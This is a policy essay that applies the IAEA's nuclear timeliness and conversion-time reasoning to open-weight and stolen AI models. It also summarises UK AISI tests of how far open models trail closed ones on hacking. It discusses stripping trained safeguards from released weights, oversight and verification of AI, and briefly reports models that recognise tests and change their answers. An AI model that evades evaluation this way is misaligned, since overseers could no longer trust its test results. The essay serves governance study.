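# Setting detection timelines for AI misuse by how quickly released models can be weaponized

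## How do nuclear inspectors decide how often to check?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Its inspectors decide how often to visit a stock of uranium or plutonium by estimating how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers publish or thieves steal. This would mean asking how quickly someone could put such a model to harmful use, how quickly anyone would notice, and how often developers and governments would have to look.

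An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up the trained model. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model and change it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models are well-known examples. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a chat website. The developer can watch how people use it and can withdraw it. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

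Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and it can weaken behaviors the developer trained into the model as well as add new ones.

Model safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others, such as filters on requests and answers or bans on abusive accounts, are part of the service around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. Nuclear safeguards are instead the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

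### Where "timely detection" comes from

Nuclear safeguards work much like an audit. A plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material, the state reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the records with what they count, weigh and measure on site. They also seal containers and install cameras. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of these states accept inspection because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to do so.

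The standard agreement between the IAEA and such a state dates from the early 1970s. Its stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make a bomb or for unknown purposes. The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant" numerically.

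In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the physicist Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, recounts that the job of finding numbers fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. In 1977, after several years' work, the group proposed figures for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. The experts offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Most of the figures are still in use.

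### From kilograms to days

The rule starts with the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, it is the amount that contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they are not critical masses.

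Cochran's organisation had argued earlier that the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. Cochran notes that much lower thresholds could also change the estimates of how long conversion takes.

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA's estimate assumes that all the necessary conversion and manufacturing facilities exist, that the state has tested its processes (for example, by making dummy components from a substitute material), and that it has already made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to transport the diverted material to the plant, assemble the weapon, and complete any later steps.

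The IAEA therefore starts counting from a very late point, when a state has prepared everything and lacks only the material. It does not claim that any particular state is in that position, but it assumes that nobody can rule this out, and a schedule designed for a slower state would be too slow to catch a faster one.

The table gives the conversion times alongside the IAEA's timeliness goals, which are its targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion of each material.

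| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these (such as oxides), unirradiated mixtures, scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

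Cochran checked the shortest conversion time, 7–10 days for metal, against the history of the Hiroshima bomb. From production and shipping dates in the summer of 1945, he concluded that Los Alamos must have made the last of the uranium components within nine days of receiving the metal. This is a reconstruction of a single case, but Los Alamos was doing the job for the first time ever, and he judged 7–10 days reasonable for a state today. He thought the three-week upper end for compounds was too long.

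Detection time links the estimate of what a state could do to the inspectors' schedule, and the IAEA has changed how it defines the term. The 2001 edition of its glossary set a standard for inspectors, defining detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. This was supposed to correspond roughly to the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the path to a bomb, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. Planners use this estimate to work out how often to check.

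### The three goals

The timeliness goals differ for three categories of material. Direct-use material can go into a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The goal is one month if it is unirradiated and three months if it is irradiated, like the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which a state must first extract from intensely radioactive waste. The goal for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium, is one year.

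At a site with only a small amount of material, the standard agreement allows no more than one routine inspection a year. At other sites, the IAEA relates inspection frequency to these timeliness goals, but it has a general duty to keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum that still works. States with large nuclear industries have pushed hard for the IAEA to keep to that minimum. Larrimore, a retired official who helped to write the inspection criteria, recalls in the memoir *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* steady pressure from governments that felt the IAEA was inspecting them too much.

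The goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. Inspectors look for it with interim visits between the full annual stocktakings. A state can also remove a significant quantity a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. A quick visit may not reveal this, so inspectors have to check whether more material is missing over the whole accounting period, usually a year, than measurement error can explain. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the resulting deadlines for unirradiated direct-use material. Inspectors have a month to detect abrupt diversion and a year from the first removal to detect protracted diversion.

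When material is diverted slowly, the frequency of checks may not be the limiting factor, because more frequent checks are useful only if each one can detect the loss. Kuperman and colleagues consider a plant that extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and measures its input to within one percent. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect from its accounts, with 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent false alarm rate, is 246 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. Weekly stocktaking would help, but a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the plant could not do one every week and still operate.

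### What a monthly visit can miss

Suppose that inspectors visit a store every *T* days and need *A* days after each visit to analyse what they found. If a state removes material just after a visit, the inspectors do not return for *T* days, and they do not know the result for another *A*. The longest delay before discovery is therefore

*T* + *A* days.

To be sure of finding the diversion before a state finishes a conversion that takes *C* days, the inspectors need *T* + *A* to be at most *C*, so they must visit at least every *C* − *A* days.

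If inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and, for illustration, need 5 days for analysis, a diversion the day after a visit could stay hidden for about 35 days. Converting the metal into finished weapon components takes 7–10 days, so the state would have had them for more than three weeks by the time the diversion was detected. To detect it before conversion was complete through visits alone, inspectors would have to come every two to five days.

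A state that knows the inspection schedule will divert material just after the inspectors leave, when it has no chance of being discovered before conversion is complete. If diversions happened at random times instead, the average delay before discovery would be *T*/2 + *A*, or 20 days, and between 7 and 17 percent of diversions would be discovered before conversion was complete.

Unpredictable visits are therefore more useful than their number suggests. If inspectors still come about once every 30 days on average but at random, the chance that a visit falls early enough to catch a given diversion in time is roughly 6 to 15 percent. That chance is low, but the state cannot avoid it by timing the diversion around visits. The IAEA has been moving toward less predictable inspections and remote monitoring for years. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2014) counted 46 facilities with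 short-notice inspection schemes and 50 where it could inspect unannounced. It also had 278 camera and radiation-monitoring systems in 123 facilities sending data to headquarters. Remote monitoring cuts *T* to almost nothing for whatever the instruments can record, but leaves *A*, the time until somebody has looked at the data and understood it.

The calculation also assumes that a visit always reveals a missing quantity, but the IAEA plans its checks to a detection probability of 90, 50 or 20 percent, with the higher values for the material closest to being usable in a bomb. At 50 percent, a diversion has an even chance of remaining undetected after the first visit.

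The other rows of the table are only slightly better. With visits every three months for spent fuel, or every year for low-enriched uranium, a diversion could go undetected for as long as the longest estimated conversion time, plus any time needed for analysis. None of the three goals ensures that inspectors would discover the diversion before the components exist if a state works as fast as the shortest estimates.

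### Rarer checks where confidence is higher

The conversion times assume that any state might have a hidden bomb factory ready. Inspections at declared sites could not show whether it did. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and the IAEA set out to assess states as a whole. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has accepted both and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

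Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of IAEA safeguards into three concepts. The original concept was built around individual facilities. Integrated safeguards, from about 2000, reduced checks at some declared sites in states for which the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion. Under the state-level concept, which the IAEA introduced in 2004, analysts map the plausible paths by which a particular state could acquire bomb material and prioritize certain steps on those paths. These priorities determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors check.

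Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* lists six factors that go into the plan for a state: the type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn; the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities; the quality of its own accounting system; the IAEA's ability to use measures such as remote monitoring there; the state's cooperation; and past experience of working with it. The second factor includes an estimate of how long the state would need for each step and for the whole path, which is conversion time worked out for one country instead of assumed for all. The analysts do not judge whether the government wants a bomb.

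According to Larrimore, integrated safeguards lengthened the detection goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, on the assumption that inspectors would probably notice secret preparations to extract the plutonium. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a state could have a small extraction plant running four to six months after starting to build it. If nobody noticed the construction, a yearly inspection of the spent fuel could come months too late.

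Kuperman and colleagues object that the relaxed schedule requires high confidence that the IAEA can find every clandestine plant in a country, and that the country cannot ship nuclear material to another country for processing. They consider both assumptions questionable. They welcome less predictable inspections and the search for hidden facilities, but only in addition to frequent checks at declared sites.

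The goals of one month, three months and one year still broadly stand. The IAEA restated all three in 2014 and said that activities based on its older facility criteria would remain the primary basis for work at declared sites in states without the broader conclusion. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, confirms that even the guidelines for integrated safeguards set minimum timeliness goals. Larrimore (2023), in *IAEA Safeguards Criteria*, reports that criteria meant to last five years from 1991 had continued in use. The concepts section of the 2022 glossary no longer has the entry that listed the three periods, but the glossary still ties inspection frequency to the timeliness goals, and its conversion times are the same as in 2001. The figures are now best understood as defaults from which the IAEA departs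 state by state.

It has become harder to tell whether inspectors meet the goals. In 2000 the IAEA scored each facility. A facility passed in full if inspectors made every check on time. It passed in part if they made the checks in more than 70 percent of the periods, and if neither the time taken to resolve anomalies nor the time between annual stocktakings ran over by more than 30 percent. According to Heinonen, 85 percent of facilities with direct-use material passed in full that year and another 7 percent passed in part. By 2010 the IAEA had stopped separating timeliness from its other goals in its annual implementation report, and the report for 2015 contained no results on whether any goals were met.

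### Too slow for the bomb, too fast for diplomacy

Cochran's main complaint is that the one-month goal is both too long and too short. It is longer than any conservative estimate of the conversion time, so a state could finish its components before inspectors were due to notice. But it is also far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the work. He doubted that the IAEA's staff could even write their report to the Board of Governors, and the Board pass it to the United Nations Security Council, in the time available.

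The first half of the complaint follows from the IAEA's own table. The second half is a judgement about politics, and the record since then supports it. According to Larrimore, the IAEA's Director General reported Iran's undeclared uranium work to the Board in June 2003, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council passed its first two resolutions in 2006. Governments might move faster if a bomb's worth of plutonium vanished from a store, which did not happen in Iran, but they would have to move about a hundred times faster to act within ten days.

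If *R* is the response time, from detecting a danger to having done something effective about it, prevention requires *T* + *A* + *R* to be no greater than *C*. For plutonium metal, *R* is months and *C* is days, so no inspection schedule can meet this condition, even with cameras and instant analysis. Only keeping less material in that form or responding faster would help.

The usual defence is that inspections can be useful even if they don't catch a diversion before the state can build a weapon, because the prospect of discovery discourages states from starting. Deterrence was part of the objective from the beginning. The IAEA admits that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify, but expects it to be stronger where detection is more capable. Even weak checks might deter. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of detecting a diversion, a government has an 80 percent chance of getting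 away with one. If it wants material for five bombs and takes it in five separate diversions with the same independent risk, its chance of escaping notice throughout falls to about a third. Discovery some weeks after a diversion still exposes the government to sanctions or attack while it has at most one or two weapons.

On this view, the exact length of the interval matters less than the near-certainty of eventual detection. Specialists have never agreed on how far to accept this. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) found opinions divided over how to define timeliness, how much of it inspectors need, and whether effort would be better spent on detecting smaller losses. Many governments were by then putting less weight on deterrence and more on assurance, meaning confidence that no diversion had taken place. A late answer may provide that confidence almost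 as well as an early one.

Inspections deter diversion only if the diverter has something to lose by being discovered. A government that has decided to seize its own declared plants and build weapons openly does not fear the next inspection. Kuperman and colleagues leave that case to other national and international countermeasures.

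## What would count as conversion in AI, and does the comparison hold?

Applying the IAEA's rule to an AI model requires deciding what corresponds to plutonium, what counts as diverting it, and how much work remains after diversion before it can do damage. Nobody appears to have published conversion times or timeliness goals for models with public or stolen weights. Parts of such a scheme exist in economic models of how fast abilities spread and in a sizeable literature comparing AI with nuclear technology in other respects.

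### From plutonium to weights

In AI, the model's weights correspond to nuclear material. Diversion is then any event that puts them in the hands of people the developer does not control, whether the developer publishes them, an employee leaks them or an outsider steals them. Theft resembles nuclear diversion because the thief wants it to stay hidden. But publication is usually legal, and the developer announces it, so no inspector is needed to establish the date. After a release, it is still uncertain what the model can do and who is using it for what.

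People can also reach an equivalent ability without taking those weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists independent development, access bought through intermediaries, a foreign competitor's release, and distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Commey assumes each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, so the rates add. If theft and a rival's release would each take two years on average, the earlier one would happen after one year on average.

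Conversion means removing the safeguards trained into a model's weights or adding abilities the model lacks. It ends when somebody has a model that can and will give a particular kind of harmful help. The counterpart of the IAEA's fully prepared state is a user who already has the hardware, data and skill, and has practised on an earlier open-weight model. Such a user would convert a model much faster than a beginner, but the IAEA's reason for planning around the fast case applies here too.

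Like nuclear material, model weights need different amounts of work before they can be weaponized. An open-weight model that has a dangerous ability and no trained refusals needs no conversion. A model that has the ability but refuses to use it needs some, and a model that lacks the ability needs more, much as low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. Commey's benchmark assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove a model's default safeguards but that the same safeguards deter opportunists, which in effect sets conversion time at zero for skilled users and leaves it long for casual ones.

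The significant quantity is harder to carry over to AI because kilograms have no direct counterpart. Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand. Several proposals count computing power ("compute") instead. Von Knebel's *Case Study* draws 13 lessons for AI standards from IAEA safeguards, including that developers who use less than a "significant quantity" of compute could be exempt, but it leaves the figure open. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, which was then emerging as a standard for extra scrutiny.

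Compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for ability. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that better algorithms get more ability from the same compute, and that models can gain abilities without another training run by reasoning for longer before answering. For weights that are already public, the natural threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through a task that used to require an expert.

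| Nuclear term | Counterpart in AI | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Weights | Copying leaves the original in place |
| Diversion | Release, leak or theft | A release is public and usually legal |
| Conversion | Removing model safeguards or adding abilities | The time varies with the user and the harmful purpose |
| Significant quantity | A level of dangerous ability | Tests measure it imprecisely |
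| Timeliness goal | How soon someone should notice that people can misuse a model | Nobody appears to have set one |

### Four clocks

Nuclear detection timelines are based mainly on one interval, the conversion time. Timelines for AI need four intervals, because a dangerous ability often appears in a closed model before anyone outside the developer has the weights of a comparably capable model.

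The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) included an early table of these gaps under the heading "time to proliferate". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls the gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer may start early if someone forecasts the ability before any model has it, or late if the developer delays disclosing it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says the success of society's preparations depends on the time between a developer telling governments about an ability and malicious actors getting it. If the lag is twelve months and the developer waits five months to tell governments, they have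 seven months to prepare.

Adaptation time runs from when someone obtains the weights until that person has a model that can and will give the harmful help. "Adaptation" here means adapting the model, whereas Toner's buffer is time for society to adapt. Commey uses a broader quantity, the delay between the release of weights and their effective use by a given group. Tasks that a user can do in parallel take as long as the slowest one, while the times for tasks that must be done in sequence add up.

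Time to harm is the time between having such a model and causing damage in the world. Nuclear conversion time also stops short of a finished weapon. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) identifies three points at which to intervene once an ability has spread. Two of them fall within time to harm: avoidance, which makes the dangerous use less likely, and defence, which blocks or softens the first harm after the use has begun. The third, remedy, limits the damage that follows from the first harm.

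Response time starts when someone detects a danger and stops when someone has done something effective about it. Announcing a fix does not stop this clock. Commey counts protection only once defenders have finished deploying it, and considers a policy that gives selected defenders a model some time before its public release. The head start is worth something only if they finish before the release and before adversaries get a substitute elsewhere. If both have constant rates, μ for the defenders and λ for the adversaries, and the head start lasts *τ*, the chance of this is

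μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)*τ*</sup>).

Suppose the defenders need six months on average (μ = 2 per year), the head start is also six months, and λ is 0.95 per year, the value in Commey's baseline. The defenders then have about a 52 percent chance of finishing in time.

Put together, the intervals give an AI version of the inspectors' condition. Let *L* be the open-weight lag, *C* the adaptation time, *H* the time to harm and *R* the response time. Let *D* be the delay between a closed model reaching the ability and someone recognising it. At worst, *D* is *T* + *A*, the interval between tests plus the time for analysis. To prevent the harm,

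*D* + *R* ≤ *L* + *C* + *H*.

With invented figures of six months for *L*, one for *C*, three for *H* and two for *D*, the response can take up to eight months. If someone steals the closed model's weights on the day the model reaches the ability, *L* is zero and the response can take only two months.

Each of these timelines depends on whose progress it measures. In the baseline, Commey assumes, rather than measures, that sophisticated adversaries who cannot get the original model take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute and that ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, about 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute, while opportunists might have almost no chance of having one. A release therefore speeds up opportunists the most. An AI conversion table would need to give times by type of user as well as type of model,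 whereas the IAEA deals only with states.

### Timing rules for a related problem

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives an explicit timeliness rule for an agreed pause in AI development. In its scenario, two rival countries both stop building stronger models while one is somewhat behind the other. If the follower secretly cheats, the total time the leader takes to detect this and restart its own programme must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner.

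In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks the longer both sides obey the pause. The follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so the later a programme secretly restarts, the faster it runs. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two. If the two governments had agreed at the outset to detect any breach within a year, and the follower cheated in month 12 and was caught ten months later, the standard would have been met but the leader would already have lost its lead. Gan built the example from scenario assumptions, so the months are illustrative. The reasoning holds wherever the other side's speed is growing, and it suggests that an AI timeliness goal should have an expiry date.

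Other authors have borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear policy, where it means the time between a government's decision to build a nuclear weapon and having one. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time at about a year. Brundage thinks some important changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, and the most dangerous activities might still take months, but says that nobody yet knows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the term to the time between a group's first attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and its success. Destroying chips would lengthen that time if algorithms did not improve, but the paper does not consider the gain clearly worth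 shutting off all AI chips.

Both uses of breakout time concern someone building a new system. A person who downloads a model's weights starts much further along, because the expensive training is already done.

### What the nuclear literature on AI has borrowed so far

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz reports no lessons about conversion times or timeliness goals. The IAEA comes up often, usually as a model for a new body that would set standards, monitor compliance and carry out inspections.

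Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA for AI in 2023. Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven institutional models for governing AI internationally that year, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA was among the most frequent examples of one of them, a body that enforces standards or restrictions. Brundage reduces the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to access and credibility. The agency would need to know where the largest data centres were and be able to inspect them, and rival governments would need to believe what it reported.

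Belfield's version is an International AI Agency that would monitor how well countries regulate their own developers, and a treaty that would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use items the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

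*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case that inspection could work. It examines the record of agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors did fail, notably the IAEA's older system, which repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Baker concludes that checking large training runs could become about as difficult as tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments start with a limited system they can expand.

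Von Knebel, who comes closest to addressing timing, recommends that overseers monitor AI facilities continuously because yearly audits would be too slow for the field. Von Knebel also warns against trusting inspection scores. Before 1991, Iraq met 100 percent of the IAEA's inspection goals while running a secret weapons programme.

Nearly all of this work is about the chips used to train a model. Controls on those chips apply before the model's weights are published. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who developed the comparison between chips and uranium, found no direct nuclear parallel for releasing trained weights and thought such releases might undermine hardware controls. Control also becomes harder as less hardware is needed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that, at lower compute thresholds, inspectors could still prevent escapes from facilities already under control, but detecting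 hidden facilities becomes intractable.

### Where the comparison strains

IAEA inspectors compare records with stock, which can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains. The same check would not reveal that somebody had copied a model's weights, because the original file would be unchanged. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, add that nuclear materials have measurable signatures and that routine inspections can pick up minute traces. They conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for something as intangible as software.

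They are right that an annual stocktaking will never reveal a theft of weights, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who had access. But the timing rule requires only the date the weights got out and an estimate of how long the next steps take. Copying makes published models easier to check, because anybody can download one and test it without a government's permission. Daley describes a dilemma in arms control, where inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military and commercial secrets, so governments restrict their access.

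A test can show that an AI model has an ability, but a failed test does not prove that the ability is absent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements for overseeing AI, including the IAEA as a proposed model, against six requirements from political theory. It rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium without being able to build a bomb, whereas judging a model's expert-level work may take experts of the same level. Some models can detect with up to 80 percent accuracy that they are being tested, and change their answers. In Rost's view, an "IAEA for AI" that did not solve this problem would copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on.

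The IAEA has a milder form of the same problem. Von Knebel recounts that in 2003 it told the Security Council it could not prove a negative in Iraq, even with exceptional powers. How much doubt to accept has always been partly a political choice. Daley observes that technical experts did not set the numbers in the early 1963 negotiations over verifying a nuclear test ban, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

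The remaining difference is that the IAEA can quantify its measurement error, while testers of AI models cannot say how likely they were to miss an ability. A positive result therefore shows that conversion time has started to run, but a negative result does not rule this out. Testers who examine only the model as published will also miss any abilities that adaptation would add, just as testing whether low-enriched uranium could explode today would miss what further enrichment would make possible.

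Toner objects that the equivalent numbers for AI are not stable. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb and the required level of enrichment kept falling, inspectors could start by watching a few large plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner thinks AI works like this, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Restricting a fixed level of ability therefore becomes more intrusive and less effective every year.

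The IAEA's conversion times have stayed the same since 2001, and no AI figure could last that long. This argues strongly against a permanent table but less strongly against the method, since planners can measure again. However, repeated measurement costs money, and each result shows only how long conversion took in the past. A cautious planner would use a shorter time than the latest measurement to allow for progress before the next one.

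In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology for international politics is the bomb. They add that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Both points complicate the comparison. Because most people who download a model have legitimate purposes, download counts are a poor measure of misuse. A model that is useful for fraud may be useless for attacking a power grid, so there is no single conversion time for "AI".

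A planner can address the first difficulty by estimating a separate time for each harmful use. The second also arises with nuclear material, because the IAEA's threshold for plutonium is a disputed line on a continuous scale. But a state just below the nuclear threshold has no bomb, while an AI model just below a threshold may already be helping people do almost as much damage as one just above it.

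The hardest difference to get around is that nobody can reverse a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one of three problems with open-weight models, along with safeguards that are easier to remove and use outside any monitored environment. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can at least hope that the state will give it back. Daley, writing about secret training runs, says that detection after someone has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning". That view is too bleak for published weights if defenders can still fix software or screen suspicious orders for dangerous materials before the harm occurs. But once a model is released, the developer can no longer decide not to publish it, and the only effective responses are defensive ones, which usually involve many more people. The last check before publication is therefore the one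 that leaves the most options.

### Borrowing the rule without the agency

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They see no such input in AI and cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

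These are arguments about denying people access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that even in the nuclear case, states and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not the IAEA, apply export controls. It doesn't take a cartel or a scarce material to estimate how long conversion takes and check often enough to act within that time. A developer could apply the rule to its own releases, and a government could apply it to the models its citizens download.

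Krawec (2026) also examined nuclear inspection piece by piece. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools, without arguing for or against a new agency. Krawec rated a public database of news, research papers and company announcements highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers was rated moderately feasible, and itemised inventories of data centre hardware were rated low because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. Hatz argues more generally that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even where nobody could copy the institution.

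Deterrence, the usual defence of inspections that come too late, does not carry over to AI. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, although 68 percent of attempts would succeed. That works on two governments that each stand to lose a valuable agreement. Someone who downloads a public model anonymously has no such agreement to lose and may never be identified. Without deterrence, the rule has to ensure that the response is complete before the harm occurs.

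## How long do open models take to match closed ones?

Several groups measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in 2026, using broadly the same method. They gave both kinds of model the same tests, looked for the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open one, and subtracted the release dates. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The lag is 4.3 months if its closest match is Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, or 6.7 months if it is Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025.

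*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed models that today's best open model has just matched. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed one. Defenders need to know the forward-looking lag, but researchers can only measure the backward-looking one because no open model has matched today's best closed models yet.

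### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

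Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering or cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 call for one to three years' experience in security, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

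At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which is from August 2025. If matching means doing at least as well as the closed model, V4-Pro's lag could be as long as eight months.

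AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5. That makes the lag just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

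AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep to a long plan. The networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so finishing one does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

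The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI compared the models at equal token limits, but for the same money a user could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for each run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would shorten the lag wherever V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but they would not help with a step it can never complete.

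AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying its figures to abilities other than hacking.

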